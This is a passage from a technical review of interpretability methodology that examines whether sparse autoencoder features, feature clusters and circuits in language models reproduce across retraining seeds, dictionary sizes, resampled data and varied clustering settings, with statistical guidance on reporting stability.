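Retraining the SAE with a new seed produces a new dictionary, so a researcher who wants to know whether a cluster reappears must first work out which new features correspond to the old ones. The ablation test on the six invented features doesn't require this step, because swapping one group for another leaves the features unchanged.

### Matching features between two dictionaries

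Shuffling an SAE's features, with each feature's encoder and decoder weights kept together, leaves its output unchanged, so feature 500 in one training run has no special relation to feature 500 in the next. Researchers therefore match features across runs by similarity, usually the cosine between decoder vectors.

The Hungarian algorithm pairs each feature in the first dictionary with a different feature in the second, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. A simpler rule matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several features may have the same partner. The choice of rule hardly affects the number of matches. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, 98% of the features matched by either rule were matched by both. The choice matters more for clusters, because two features with the same partner will always seem to share a cluster.

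Either way, the researcher needs a threshold, since the closest available partner may still be unrelated. The usual choice is a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. In the 768-dimensional activation space of GPT-2 Small, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two features the same, because features from two different runs can each match the same feature in a third run at 0.7 and still be at right angles to each other.

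Some evidence supports a threshold of this kind. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the similarities of matched pairs fell into two separate groups, one high and one low. But the best threshold may differ between models. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma-2-2b, after exploratory tests. Using 0.7 for both would have made more of the Gemma features look new, so a match rate is hard to interpret without its threshold.

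Decoder cosine is also only one way to judge whether two features are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or always fire together and have orthogonal decoder vectors, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. They also show that if the rest of the network acted linearly, two features could not be more similar in their effects than in their firing patterns.

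Suvorikova and colleagues' alternative to all-or-nothing matching uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities with the smallest total penalty. The method weights each feature by its average squared activation, then moves the weight of one dictionary onto the other, with a small penalty for moves between similar features. Suppose a feature in one run splits in the next into two features with the same decoder vector, which carry 70% and 30% of its squared activation. The transport plan can record exactly those shares, whereas one-to-one assignment must pick one of the two features as the match. They also give confidence intervals for such shares by resampling documents. These intervals apply only to SAEs that already exist, so they don't cover what another seed would have produced.

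### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose compared pairs of SAEs that were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine above 0.7 each time. By this strict test, two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

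Training more SAEs only slowly reduces the share of features that have no counterpart in another SAE. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. The curve that best fitted this decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unmatched even after many more runs.

Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given only a short explanation of this feature predicted which texts activated it with 86.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the feature's similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. A researcher could reasonably put such a feature in a cluster for legal citations and then not find it after retraining.

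Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic, and argue that researchers should routinely measure and report consistency between runs. Their measure is the average similarity of matched features:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|\cos\left(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here $F$ is the number of features in each dictionary, $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder vectors of the two runs, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one assignment. A value of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from the order and signs of their features. Song and colleagues reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M.

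The average of 0.80 does not contradict the 42%, because an average cosine is not a share of matched features. It could mean that every feature has a partner at 0.80, or that three quarters have one at 0.95 and the rest have one at 0.35. The average is also somewhat favourable, since the researchers picked the settings for each type of SAE that gave the highest consistency across three runs. The mean cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common, so a cluster of rare features is at greater risk than the overall average suggests.

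The studies differ on which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues got higher scores from TopK SAEs than from the older standard type, which limits activity with a penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. One likely reason is that many features in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs hardly ever fired, and these features matched poorly and lowered the average. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the standard SAEs were more stable but captured only 83% of the variation in the activations, while TopK SAEs of similar sparsity captured 89%.

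Dictionaries can recover the true features well and still score low on consistency between runs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data built from 80 known ones. The learned features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but the consistency between runs was only 0.77. Because there were more learned features than true ones, several could represent the same true feature, and these extra features differed between runs.

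### What changes with dictionary size

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results when they increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 features. The share of features that almost never reappeared fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Researchers therefore can't infer a dictionary's stability from its size alone.

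Leask and colleagues studied how the features themselves change with dictionary size, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if a feature added information the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if the smaller dictionary already had it. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours was only about 0.3.

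Larger dictionaries also contain features that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe any coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger one can have nine features, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Training favours the larger set because it rewards having few active features. To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Across the dictionary, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, so many of these breakdowns are incomplete.

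A partition has to put each combined feature in a single cluster, even if it fits several. The Einstein feature, for example, could go with scientists, Germany or famous people. The invented feature D raises a similar problem if it responds to numerical programs. A dictionary with separate features for the parts would avoid this, so some of the uncertainty about clusters comes from the dictionary and would remain even with a perfect clustering algorithm.

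*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues for more stability across dictionary sizes. The researchers used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73% of the features for one model and 69% for the other had a match at 0.7 in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Matching features by firing pattern instead gave 60% and 66%.

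These results fit with Leask and colleagues' better than they appear to. Even 73% of 4,096 features is only about 3,000, or 2.3% of the largest dictionary, so most of a small dictionary can persist in a large one whose features are mostly new. Clustering the large dictionary would mainly sort features that the small one lacks, and a researcher who found a cluster at one size should not expect to find it at another.

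The same researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of the features matched. They also compared principal components, an older way of finding the main directions of variation, and at most 15% matched. Many of an SAE's features therefore recur when it is retrained on different text, but often fewer than half do.

### Reappearance across 96 runs

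Two runs can only show whether a feature reappeared once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 of them active at a time. They took one run as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. The estimated reappearance probability of feature $i$ is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)},\ d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

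where $N$ = 95, $d_i^{(0)}$ is the feature's decoder vector in the anchor run, and $d_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder vector of feature $j$ in run $k$. The bracketed term is 1 if run $k$ contains a match and 0 otherwise. Because the seeds are independent, the number of runs with a match follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 95 tosses of a biased coin.

The mean was about 0.75, so one further run would contain a match for roughly three quarters of the anchor's features. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because the test ignores the encoder, but the two studies also used different models and examined different parts of them. The mean describes few individual features well, because many reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it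 is at most 0.05. They report that 52% of features are stable and 10% unstable in one table, but 45% and 8% in another table for what looks like the same setting.

More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Reducing sparsity by allowing 80 active features instead of 32 raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%.

Unstable features tend to respond to the surface form of the text. Their explanations typically mention words that start with "Tor" or contain "cran", while stable features more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 features into stable and unstable. Unstable features also fire less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

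To see how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of them from the reconstruction. In a separate test, they removed a quarter as many stable features, because stable features are more active. At average rates, four unstable features would together fire more often than one stable feature. Even so, removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened the model's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

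A researcher could therefore cluster only the stable features and lose little of what the SAE contributes to ordinary predictions. But because these tests average over a large sample of text, they can't rule out that an unstable feature matters a lot in the rare contexts where it fires, which might be the ones a safety researcher cares about.

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen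 unstable one 82% of the time. The corresponding figure was 61% for firing frequency alone and 87% for six statistics together.

Crowded features were more likely to reappear across runs, although the researchers had expected that every run would have to find the isolated ones. This result is mildly encouraging for clusters, because a cosine-based clustering would most readily group crowded features. However, crowding predicts only whether a feature will reappear, not whether it will keep the same neighbours.

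### Shared subspaces and shared partitions

A feature may fail to reappear because the new run learned nothing in that part of activation space, or because it learned different directions there. Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence for the second explanation. They measured the effective rank of the unstable decoder vectors, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the vectors spread. It was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable vectors.

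They then checked whether the unstable features of different runs occupy the same subspace. They took the $r$ directions that best summarise the unstable features of run $a$, and calculated how much of the unstable features of another run $s$ lies within them:

$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)\,X_s\|^2}{\|X_s\|^2}$$

The columns of $X_s$ are the unstable decoder vectors of run $s$, and $P_a(r)$ projects them onto the chosen directions of run $a$. The result was close to the one obtained with the best directions of run $s$ itself. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder vectors in one run worked almost as well in others.

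The unstable features occupy a recognisable but large region. An effective rank of 59% to 65% corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions. A random direction would have around 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so a high overlap at large $r$ means little. Overlap at small $r$ is more informative because chance overlap would be low there.

To show how such a pattern could arise, the researchers built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces the runs learned for them were clearly more alike than random subspaces.

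Free choice of directions within the plane cannot fully explain a figure that low. Every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four evenly spaced directions, and the 0.7 threshold allows matches up to nearly 46 degrees apart. If each run had placed even a few well-spread features in the plane, almost all of them would have matched. The SAEs must have covered the plane poorly or mixed in directions from outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the model shows one possible mechanism but does not prove that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

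Lim and colleagues also tested whether the features that reappear are true matches, since a feature in a crowded region could pass the threshold by matching a nearby direction that represents something else. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. This is good evidence that stable features are the same in different runs, but it doesn't show what happens to the unstable ones.

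If unstable features are different descriptions of the same subspace, a group may be reproducible when its members are not. Suppose that the decoder vectors of A, B and C are at right angles to each other, and that a second run learns these three instead:

$$A' = \tfrac{1}{3}(2A + 2B - C), \quad B' = \tfrac{1}{3}(-A + 2B + 2C), \quad C' = \tfrac{1}{3}(2A - B + 2C)$$

The new vectors span the same three-dimensional space as A, B and C. But none of them has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any of those three, so at a threshold of 0.7 the whole code cluster would seem to have disappeared.

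However, even if every run recovered the space spanned by all six features, this would not favour P1, P2 or P3, because all three are ways of dividing up features within that space. Gerasimov and colleagues also measured one subspace for all the unstable features in a dictionary, whereas a claim about clusters concerns many small groups. A direct test would take the subspace of one published cluster and measure how much of the most similar cluster in another run lies inside it, then repeat the measurement with random groups of the same size from the same region.

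### Counting co-clustering across retrained dictionaries

When most features have good matches, retraining can give a co-clustering frequency for each pair of features. The researcher trains several dictionaries, clusters each one separately with the same procedure, and matches the features of one run, the anchor, to those of every other run. The co-clustering frequency for a pair of anchor features is the share of the other runs in which their counterparts fall in the same cluster. One-to-one assignment is safer than nearest-neighbour matching, which can give both features the same counterpart.

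The result depends on how the researcher treats features without a match. Suppose the 100 partitions of the six invented features came from retrainings in which all six had a match, and that D had no match in 25 further retrainings. A, B and C shared a cluster in all 125 runs, and so did E and F.

| Pair | Runs without D left out | Runs without D counted as apart | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
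| D and E | 40/100 = 0.40 | 40/125 = 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| D and A | 35/100 = 0.35 | 35/125 = 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| E and F | 125/125 = 1.00 | 125/125 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first count measures how often D and E share a cluster when both exist. The second estimates how often a new run would contain both of them in one cluster. The range gives the results if D had joined E in none or all of the 25 missing runs. Researchers can report any of these, as long as they say which one it is and how often each feature had a match. Leaving out unmatched runs without saying so makes a clustering look more reproducible than it is, because the pairs that are hardest to find again contribute the fewest runs.

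The count also omits any feature that the anchor run happened to miss, since that feature never enters the matrix. Repeating the analysis with a few different anchors shows how much this matters. Similarly, one can compute the ARI and VI only for features with a match in both runs.

Clustering tokens instead of features avoids the matching problem, because the tokens of a fixed text are the same whichever dictionary is used. The researcher records which features fire on each token in each run, clusters the tokens separately for every run, and counts how often each pair of tokens shares a cluster. The ARI and VI can be applied directly to these clusterings. However, the results describe groups of tokens rather than groups of features, and, as in Gordon and colleagues' study, each token gets only one cluster however many features are active on it.

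A researcher who wants to keep feature clusters can list the tokens on which each cluster's features fire and compare these lists between runs. This could detect a code cluster whose members have changed from features A, B and C to three mixtures of them.

Researchers can also make the features themselves more reproducible before clustering. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. A researcher could then cluster its features, but would still need to repeat the clustering several times.

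### How much a few retrainings can show

Suppose that two features share a cluster in 10 out of 10 independent retrainings. The natural estimate of their co-clustering frequency is 100%, but a pair with a lower true frequency could easily have produced the same result. If the true frequency is $p$, the chance of 10 out of 10 is $p^{10}$. The lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

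$$p_{low} = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

Ten perfect results are therefore compatible with a pair that separates in almost a third of all retrainings. With other numbers of runs, the limits are as follows:

| Retrainings, all with the pair together | Lower limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 36 | 90% |
| 72 | 95% |

The same formula applies to the reappearance of single features. Lim and colleagues labelled a feature stable if it had matches in two other runs, but two matches alone are compatible with a reappearance probability of only 16%. Most such features are probably much more stable than that, because relatively few features in GPT-2 fell between the extremes of never and always reappearing. Lim and colleagues also repeated the analysis with five seeds, and the predictions did not get worse. To make the same argument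 about pairs of features, a researcher would first have to show that their co-clustering frequencies also lie mostly near 0 or 1.

Large dictionaries make the problem worse. If 10,000 pairs of features each had a 70% chance of being clustered together in any one retraining, about 280 of them would still be together in all 10. Someone who searched the matrix for pairs that were always together would find these alongside the truly stable ones.

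The sample size is the number of independent runs. Nine SAEs form 36 pairs of dictionaries, as in Paulo and Belrose's study, but they are still nine runs, and treating the 36 comparisons as independent would make the interval far too narrow. The sample size should also exclude the anchor if the researcher chose the pair of features because they shared a cluster there.

Estimating intermediate frequencies takes even more runs. If the 100 partitions of the six features came from independent retrainings, the 95% interval for how often D and E cluster together would be about 30% to 50%, and for D and A about 26% to 45%. Chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one between 40% and 35%. If those were the true frequencies, it would take about 1,150 retrainings before the estimated gap was likely to be twice its standard error. Reporting that D has no settled cluster is more accurate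 and requires fewer retrainings.

These limits apply only to retrainings of the same kind as those the researcher ran. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training text and its order fixed, so their results measure only sensitivity to the initial weights. Lim and colleagues note that the shared order probably made features easier to match. A pair that stayed together in 72 such retrainings might still separate in the first run on different text.

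## Evidence from resampling the data and changing the settings

A researcher can also keep one trained dictionary and vary later choices, such as the text sample or the clustering settings. Every run then uses the same features, so the researcher doesn't have to match them across runs. Clustering also takes much less compute than training an SAE, so they can repeat it hundreds of times.

### Resampling whole documents

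For clusters based on joint firing, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw documents at random from the original collection, with replacement, until the new sample has as many documents as the original. Some documents will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Count again how often features fire together, and recompute the similarities.
3. Run the clustering algorithm with the same settings as before.
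4. Record which pairs of features share a cluster, then return to step 1.

The repetitions give a co-clustering frequency for each pair of features. This method, the bootstrap, uses the collected documents as a stand-in for all the text the researcher might have collected. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original documents on average, so a feature that fires in only one document is missing from about 37% of the samples. The researcher has to decide how to count those samples, as with unmatched features after retraining.

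Subsampling, an alternative to the bootstrap, draws a smaller set of documents without replacement. Samples of half the documents vary about as much as bootstrap samples, but samples of 90% vary only a third as much, which makes clusters look more stable than they are.

The researcher should resample whole documents because tokens from the same document are not independent. Suppose that D and E fire together in 200 of 20,000 blocks of text, and all 200 blocks come from 10 of the 1,000 documents. The count of 200 typically varies by about 14 if the researcher resamples blocks, but by about 63 if the researcher resamples documents, because each of those 10 documents adds 20 to the count every time it is drawn. The larger figure is more realistic, since a new text collection could easily contain 7 or 13 such documents. For the same reason, resampling sources is safer if many documents come from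 one source, such as a code repository.

Resampling documents cannot test a clustering based on cosine similarities between decoder vectors, because those similarities are calculated without using the documents. Every sample gives the same similarities, so any variation in the clusters comes from random choices within the clustering algorithm. If the algorithm makes no random choices, any two features that share a cluster will have a co-clustering frequency of 100%.

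### A language tree with bootstrap support

Kim, Kim and Mortensen (2026), in *Scaling Self-Supervised Speech Models Uncovers Deep Linguistic Relationships*, used this kind of bootstrap on models that identify spoken languages. They averaged a model's final-layer activations over all the recordings of a language, which gave one vector for each of 49 languages, and then built a tree by merging similar languages step by step. To find out how much the tree depended on the recordings, they resampled each language's audio files 1,000 times and built a new tree each time. The support for a branch $S$ is the share of the $B$ = 1,000 trees that contain exactly that group of languages:

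$$\hat{p}(S) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\left[S \in \mathcal{T}_b\right]$$

where $\mathcal{T}_b$ is the set of branches in tree $b$.

In the largest model, which covers 4,017 languages, a branch of Mandarin, Cantonese, Korean and Japanese had 100% support, meaning it appeared in every tree, and one of Iranian and Turkic languages had 95%. The paper's most striking branch, which joins Papuan, Oceanic and Australian languages, had 57%, though Kim and colleagues call it robust. That figure may understate how stable the group is, because a tree counts against the branch if even one language moves in or out.

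Māori and English also had 100% support, although they belong to unrelated families. Kim and colleagues suggest that colonial contact and bilingualism explain the pairing. Whatever the reason, the support shows only that the model places the two languages together whichever of these recordings one uses. They also report that 36 of the 37 branches with more than 50% support match a known family or area of contact. That is impressive, but the count must include Māori and English as a case of contact, so the test is fairly lenient.

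### Scores for clusters and single features

In *Consensus Clustering*, a paper on gene expression data, Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003) set out the standard way to combine many resampled clusterings. They resample the items themselves, so two items are not always both present, and the formula corrects for this:

$$M(i,j) = \frac{\sum_h M^{(h)}(i,j)}{\sum_h I^{(h)}(i,j)}$$

Here $M^{(h)}(i,j)$ is 1 if items $i$ and $j$ share a cluster in resample $h$ and 0 otherwise, while $I^{(h)}(i,j)$ is 1 if both items are in that resample. The result is a matrix $M$ of co-clustering frequencies. The consensus of a cluster is the average of $M$ over all pairs of its members, and an item's consensus with a cluster is its average $M$ with the cluster's other members.

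Suppose the 100 partitions of the six invented features came from 100 resamples of the documents. The cluster {D, E, F} then has a consensus of (0.40 + 0.40 + 1.00)/3 = 0.60. D's item consensus is 0.40 with that cluster and 0.35 with {A, B, C}, so the cluster's consensus is lowered by D's unstable assignment.

Another approach scores each published cluster by how well it survives. As Hennig notes in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007), some clusters in a partition may be very stable and others extremely unstable. His method finds the most similar cluster in each resample, measures the overlap by the Jaccard similarity and takes the average:

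$$\bar{J}(C) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\max_{C' \in P_b}\frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C \cup C'|}$$

where $P_b$ is the partition from resample $b$. The manual for Hennig's software, R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, gives some guidelines. A valid, stable cluster should average at least 0.75, and a highly stable one at least 0.85. Between 0.6 and 0.75 there may be a pattern, but its exact membership is very doubtful, and clusters below 0.6 should not be trusted. These figures are for bootstrapping the clustered items, so they are only a rough guide when the researcher resamples documents.

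The scores for the six features depend heavily on the measure:

| Cluster | Appears in | Exact reappearance | Mean Jaccard | Cluster consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | P1 and P3 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| {D, E, F} | P1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| {A, B, C, D} | P2 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| {E, F} | P2 and P3 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| {D} | P3 | 0.25 | 0.47 | Undefined |

P1 and P2 place D in different clusters, but a researcher who published either one could report that both of its clusters have a mean Jaccard above 0.75. The mean Jaccard is lenient because {D, E, F} still scores 2/3 when D is placed elsewhere. Exact reappearance, the measure used for the language tree, is harsh and gives {E, F} only 0.60, although E and F are always clustered together. The mean Jaccard is suitable for a claim that a cluster as a whole persists, but a claim about one feature requires that feature's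 row of the co-clustering matrix.

Semoglou and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Assigning Confidence*, propose a score for each item, called CAKE. They run the same algorithm $R$ times with the same number of clusters, and use the Hungarian algorithm to match up the clusters of every two runs. The first component, $c_i$, is the share of all pairs of runs in which item $i$ is in matching clusters. The second uses the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the item's silhouette scores across runs:

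$$\tilde{S}_i = \max(0,\ \mu_i - \sigma_i)$$

The CAKE score is either the product $c_i\tilde{S}_i$ or the harmonic mean $2c_i\tilde{S}_i/(c_i + \tilde{S}_i)$.

$c_i$ is 0.34 for D and 1 for the other five features, if P1 and P2 are each given an empty third cluster so that they can be matched with P3. The silhouette component is included to flag items that are always assigned to the same cluster but fit it badly. It also means that a CAKE score is not a probability. Arora and colleagues' 16 supernodes had an average silhouette score of 0.07. A neuron with that score in every run would get a CAKE score of 0.07 or 0.13, depending on the formula, even if it never changed supernode. CAKE scores are therefore better for ranking features than for stating how certain each feature's cluster assignment is.

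Semoglou and Pavlopoulos tested the ranking on 15 datasets with known classes by removing the 30% of items with the lowest scores. On a set of small images of digits, this raised the ARI with the true classes from 0.63 to 0.79 when items were ranked by the harmonic mean, and to 0.77 when they were ranked only by agreement between runs. The silhouette component therefore added little on this dataset, though it helped much more on some others.

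In the tests, the scores settled after about 30 to 40 runs, but the mathematical guarantee for $c_i$ is much weaker. With the 20 runs used in most of the experiments, it places no limit on the chance of ranking two items in the wrong order unless their true values differ by more than 0.53.

### How much circuits change

Circuits are sets of connections within a model that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Like clustering, finding a circuit involves turning noisy scores into yes-or-no membership, although circuits are not partitions. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how stable the results are. The method it studied estimates how much the output would change if a connection carried the signal from an altered prompt, combines these scores over many prompts, and selects a small set of important connections.

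They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three simple language tasks. The table gives the average overlap between circuits and the average circuit error, which is the share of prompts where the circuit's answer differs from the full model's:

| What changed | Jaccard similarity | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement, 100 times | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets of the same general kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
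| Prompts reworded | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is surprising because new datasets also contain sampling noise. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate while the general mechanism is more robust, but this does not fully explain why resampling had the larger effect. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers did not reword the prompts for one task.

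Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When the researchers computed the effects of connections in GPT-2 Small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Better estimation would reduce the variation but not eliminate it, because a connection that matters for some prompts and not for others has no single correct value for its importance.

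Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size with a similarity of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections. They add that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, since some of it may come from limited data or approximation error.

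### Reporting a grid of settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and compared seven settings of the method. These are four of the results for the instruction-tuned Llama model, on a task where it has to predict a year later than the one in the prompt:

| Scoring method | How scores are combined | Replacement signal | Connections | Circuit error | Jaccard with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
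| Integrated gradients | Sum | Average | 28 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | Sum | Altered prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | Median | Altered prompt | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Simple gradients | Sum | Altered prompt | 23 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The circuits reproduce the model's answers about equally well, although their connections differ greatly. The choice between sum and median matters more than the choice of replacement signal. Changing the replacement signal reduced the circuit from 28 connections to 16 and added none, since a Jaccard similarity of 0.57 between circuits of those sizes is possible only if the larger contains all of the smaller. After the further change from sum to median, only 3 of the 10 connections were in the original circuit. On the other two tasks, disagreement between the circuits matters less because every circuit in this comparison gave a different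 answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

A clustering study can use the same kind of table. Suppose that the 100 partitions of the six features came from four settings, with 25 resamples of the documents for each:

| Similarity measure | Neighbours per feature | P1 | P2 | P3 | D with E | D with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap coefficient | 2 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Overlap coefficient | 3 | 19 | 1 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
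| Jaccard | 2 | 1 | 16 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Jaccard | 3 | 0 | 18 | 7 | 0 | 0.72 |
| All settings | | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

All rows but the last show that D usually joins the mathematics features under the overlap coefficient and the code features under Jaccard, and that the number of neighbours hardly matters. The last row alone suggests that D moves around at random, so a researcher who reported only the average might collect more text, which would not help. The useful next step would be to decide which similarity measure suits the claim.

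The average also depends on which settings the researcher included. If two more Jaccard settings gave the same results as the first two, the overall frequency for D and E would fall from 0.40 to 0.27, even though the researcher had learned nothing new about either feature. Researchers usually have no principled way to weight the settings, so it is better to report the results for each setting separately.

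The number of clusters needs particular care because two random features share one of $k$ equal-sized clusters about $1/k$ of the time. The ARI also falls when one partition subdivides the clusters of another. For example, if a researcher divides thousands of features into two halves and then splits one of them in half, the ARI between the two partitions is 0.75. It therefore helps to report whether each small cluster lies within a larger one. Kim and colleagues compared their models with known language families at every number of clusters from 2 to 20, so readers can see how much the largest model's advantage depends on that number.

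A full grid tests every combination of choices, so it grows quickly. Five similarity measures, four neighbourhood sizes, four numbers of clusters and two algorithms make 160 settings, or 16,000 clusterings with 100 resamples each. Changing one choice at a time from the published setting needs only 12 settings, but it misses cases where two choices matter only in combination. Either approach is more informative than a general statement that the results are robust, like Gordon and colleagues'. The researcher should choose the settings before seeing the results, since a grid of near-identical settings will make almost any clustering look robust.

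### Stable clusterings that are wrong

Monti and colleagues assume that the more robust clusters are to resampling, the more confident we can be that they represent real structure. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reports that researchers also commonly use this stability to choose the number of clusters. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál) showed that stability can be misleading for both purposes.

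They studied algorithms that minimise an objective, as k-means does with the average squared distance to the nearest cluster centre. They measured instability by clustering two independent samples and counting the share of pairs of points on which the results disagree. They proved that this disagreement shrinks to zero as the samples grow if exactly one clustering minimises the objective for the whole population. This holds even when the data has no real clusters. For example, points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters, but the single best solution for any $k$ is to cut the line into $k$ equal pieces, so with enough data k-means is stable at 2, 3 or 50 clusters.

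In another of their examples, half the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16, so there are clearly two groups. With $k$ = 3, the algorithm has to split one of them, and the result is unstable because both splits are equally good. But if slightly more than half the points are in the right-hand group, splitting that group becomes the single best solution, and the result is stable even though three is no better an answer than before. Ben-David, Pál and Simon later showed in *Stability of k-Means Clustering* that the number of optimal solutions alone determines whether k-means is stable in this sense.

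This result matters for language models because text is so plentiful. Suppose P1 fits the invented features very slightly better than P2 and P3. In a sample of 50,000 documents, noise often changes which partition fits best, so D's cluster changes too. In a sample of five million, the noise would be a tenth as large, and P1 might fit best almost every time. The co-clustering frequency for D and E would then rise from 0.40 to nearly 1, even though P1's advantage was as small as before. Researchers should therefore report the number of documents and the difference in fit between the best partitions alongside any co-clustering frequency.

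Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) found a partial link between stability and structure. A clustering is stable if few points lie near its boundaries, but a stable clustering can still have boundaries that run through crowded regions. *M3C*, a study of consensus clustering, shows the practical risk of relying on stability, using simulated data with no clusters. The consensus matrices became steadily more stable as the number of clusters rose, and a standard criterion chose 10, the highest number tried. Researchers usually detect this problem by comparing the results with a null model.

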